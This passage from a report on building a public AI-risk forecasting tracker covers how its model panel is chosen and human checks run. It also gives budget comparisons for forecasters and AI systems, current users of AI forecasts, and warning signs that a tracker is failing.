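AIRO uses the four models that score highest on a capability index, with no more than one from each family, so it will replace them as better ones appear. Each replacement could move the forecast even when nothing has happened. If Opus 5 were replaced by a model that gave the same forecast as GPT-6 Astra, the median for 2050 would rise from 6% to at least 6.75%. Running the old and new models side by side for a few months would show how much of a change came from the switch. All four original models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose accidents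 AIRO is meant to forecast. Adding models from other companies would do little harm, even if they scored slightly lower.

Human checks could follow Metaculus's comparison of bots and professional forecasters. Each quarter, the professionals would answer a different sample of the questions without seeing the AI forecasts, and staff would investigate any large disagreements. These checks would matter most for conditional questions, on which AI is weaker. Alexander estimates that ordinary models like ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a tracker wouldn't have to depend on a startup.

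Bright Line Watch offers a model for the archive. Its public page shows which questions changed after the forecasts were made, and lists the date Metaculus settled a question separately from the date the event happened, so readers can check that nobody has quietly changed a question to suit a forecast.

### A budget

If 12 pro forecasters each spent half an hour on every question in a 60-question bank four times a year, the work would take 1,440 hours and cost $108,000 a year at $75 an hour. Twelve people are enough for a useful median, since gains from averaging level off at around ten.

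For comparison, LEAP pays its experts $166.67 a survey, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it, or about $227 an hour. Its superforecasters earn $83.33 and spend 90 minutes, or about $56 an hour. True hourly pay is probably lower, because the survey's timer stops when people leave the page to do research. The AI row uses Astral Codex Ten's figure of $8 for the cost of one forecast.

| Who forecasts | Cost per year |
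|---|---|
| 12 pros at $75 an hour | $108,000 |
| 12 superforecasters at LEAP's rate | $80,000 |
| 12 experts at LEAP's rate | $327,000 |
| 12 experts at LEAP's rate and speed, about eight minutes a question | $87,000 |
| 3 AI systems, once a month, at $8 a forecast | $17,000 |

The superforecasters look like the best value, but each of the twelve would have to work 120 hours a year. If they left at the same rate as LEAP's members, the organisers would need to replace five or six every year. Experts cost more, but officials may take them more seriously.

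Staff would probably cost more than the forecasters. If one full-time editor and some part-time technical help cost $250,000 a year, the total with pro forecasters and AI systems would be about $375,000. The grant that started INFER, nearly $8 million over two years, would have covered that for 21 years. FRI's early grant of $6.3 million would have covered almost 17. LEAP is more expensive, since paying everyone from its first three rounds for a full year would cost about $870,000 before staff costs.

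So money is a smaller obstacle than the history of closures suggests, provided the sponsor commits it at the start. At a 4% return, about $3 million up front would cover the $375,000 annual budget for ten years. This would remove the risk of a failed renewal, but the sponsor could no longer stop the project if nobody used the forecasts. It could keep some of that power by withholding a third of the money until a named user had acted on a forecast.

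### Who uses AI forecasts now

The clearest public example is a funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In the XPT, FRI's 2022 tournament, forecasters expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. The head of FRI says this was partly why Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better benchmarks. The funder's public call cites the tournament, so an outsider can check at least part of the claim. The funder also says its grantmakers often put probabilities on how their grants will turn out.

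Evidence about AI companies is thinner. FRI says some of its confidential work has informed companies' policies on what safeguards more capable models need. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows what a forecast that informs such policies could look like. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% a year if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on laboratory problems. A company could promise not to release a model with those abilities until it had a particular safeguard, and outsiders could check whether it kept the promise.

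Companies also make forecasts to influence governments. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says its author knew of no other official AGI forecast from an AI company, and gives reasons to doubt this one. The forecast came from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive and involved no panel or scoring. A public tracker would at least give officials another forecast to compare it with.

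There is more evidence that governments are interested in forecasts than that they use them. FRI says it has advised senior US national security officials and presented to bodies including the Congressional Budget Office, but it has published no example of a decision that changed as a result. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, produced AI forecasts for US policymakers. In the project's report, Aldred hoped that future workshops would be "even more directly useful for policy decisions".

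Alexander thinks effective altruists will take forecasts seriously sooner than politicians will, so the first committed user is likely to be a grantmaker. The organisation that paid for the tracker might then also be its only user, and if it lost interest, the tracker would have neither funding nor users.

### Early signs that a tracker is failing

A tracker can stay online for years after it has stopped being useful. The warning levels below are rough judgements because few sites have published enough data to set them precisely.

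| Warning sign | When to worry | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Questions wait for a ruling | More than one in ten is a month overdue | None with public figures |
| Forecasts go stale | Most are older than the last major AI news | Old Metaculus questions, before forecasts began to expire |
| Only one person can run the site | No second person has settled a question or updated the software this year | PredictionBook |
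| One sponsor pays most of the bill | Less than a year's money is left, with no written offer | SciCast |
| The panel changes faster than its opinions | The median moves, but returning members' forecasts don't | None yet known |
| Nobody needs the answers | No outside user has asked for a question or cited a forecast in a year | Google's Gleangen, in part |
| Questions are too easy | AI passes the forecast level before the next round | LEAP's software forecast |
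| People copy the AI | Pros' forecasts move towards the models' after the pros see them | None yet measured |

The last sign is easy to miss because agreement between people and AI looks reassuring. Organisers can test for it by hiding the AI forecasts from half the pros in each round. If only the pros who see those forecasts move closer to them, the pros are no longer an independent check on the AI.

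Organisers can also plan for closure while they still have money. FutureSearch's checker needed 13 minutes per question with AI help, and at that rate settling 60 questions would take about 13 hours. If organisers set aside a little money and a library or university agreed in advance to keep the archive, someone could settle the questions as they came due, even years after the last forecast.
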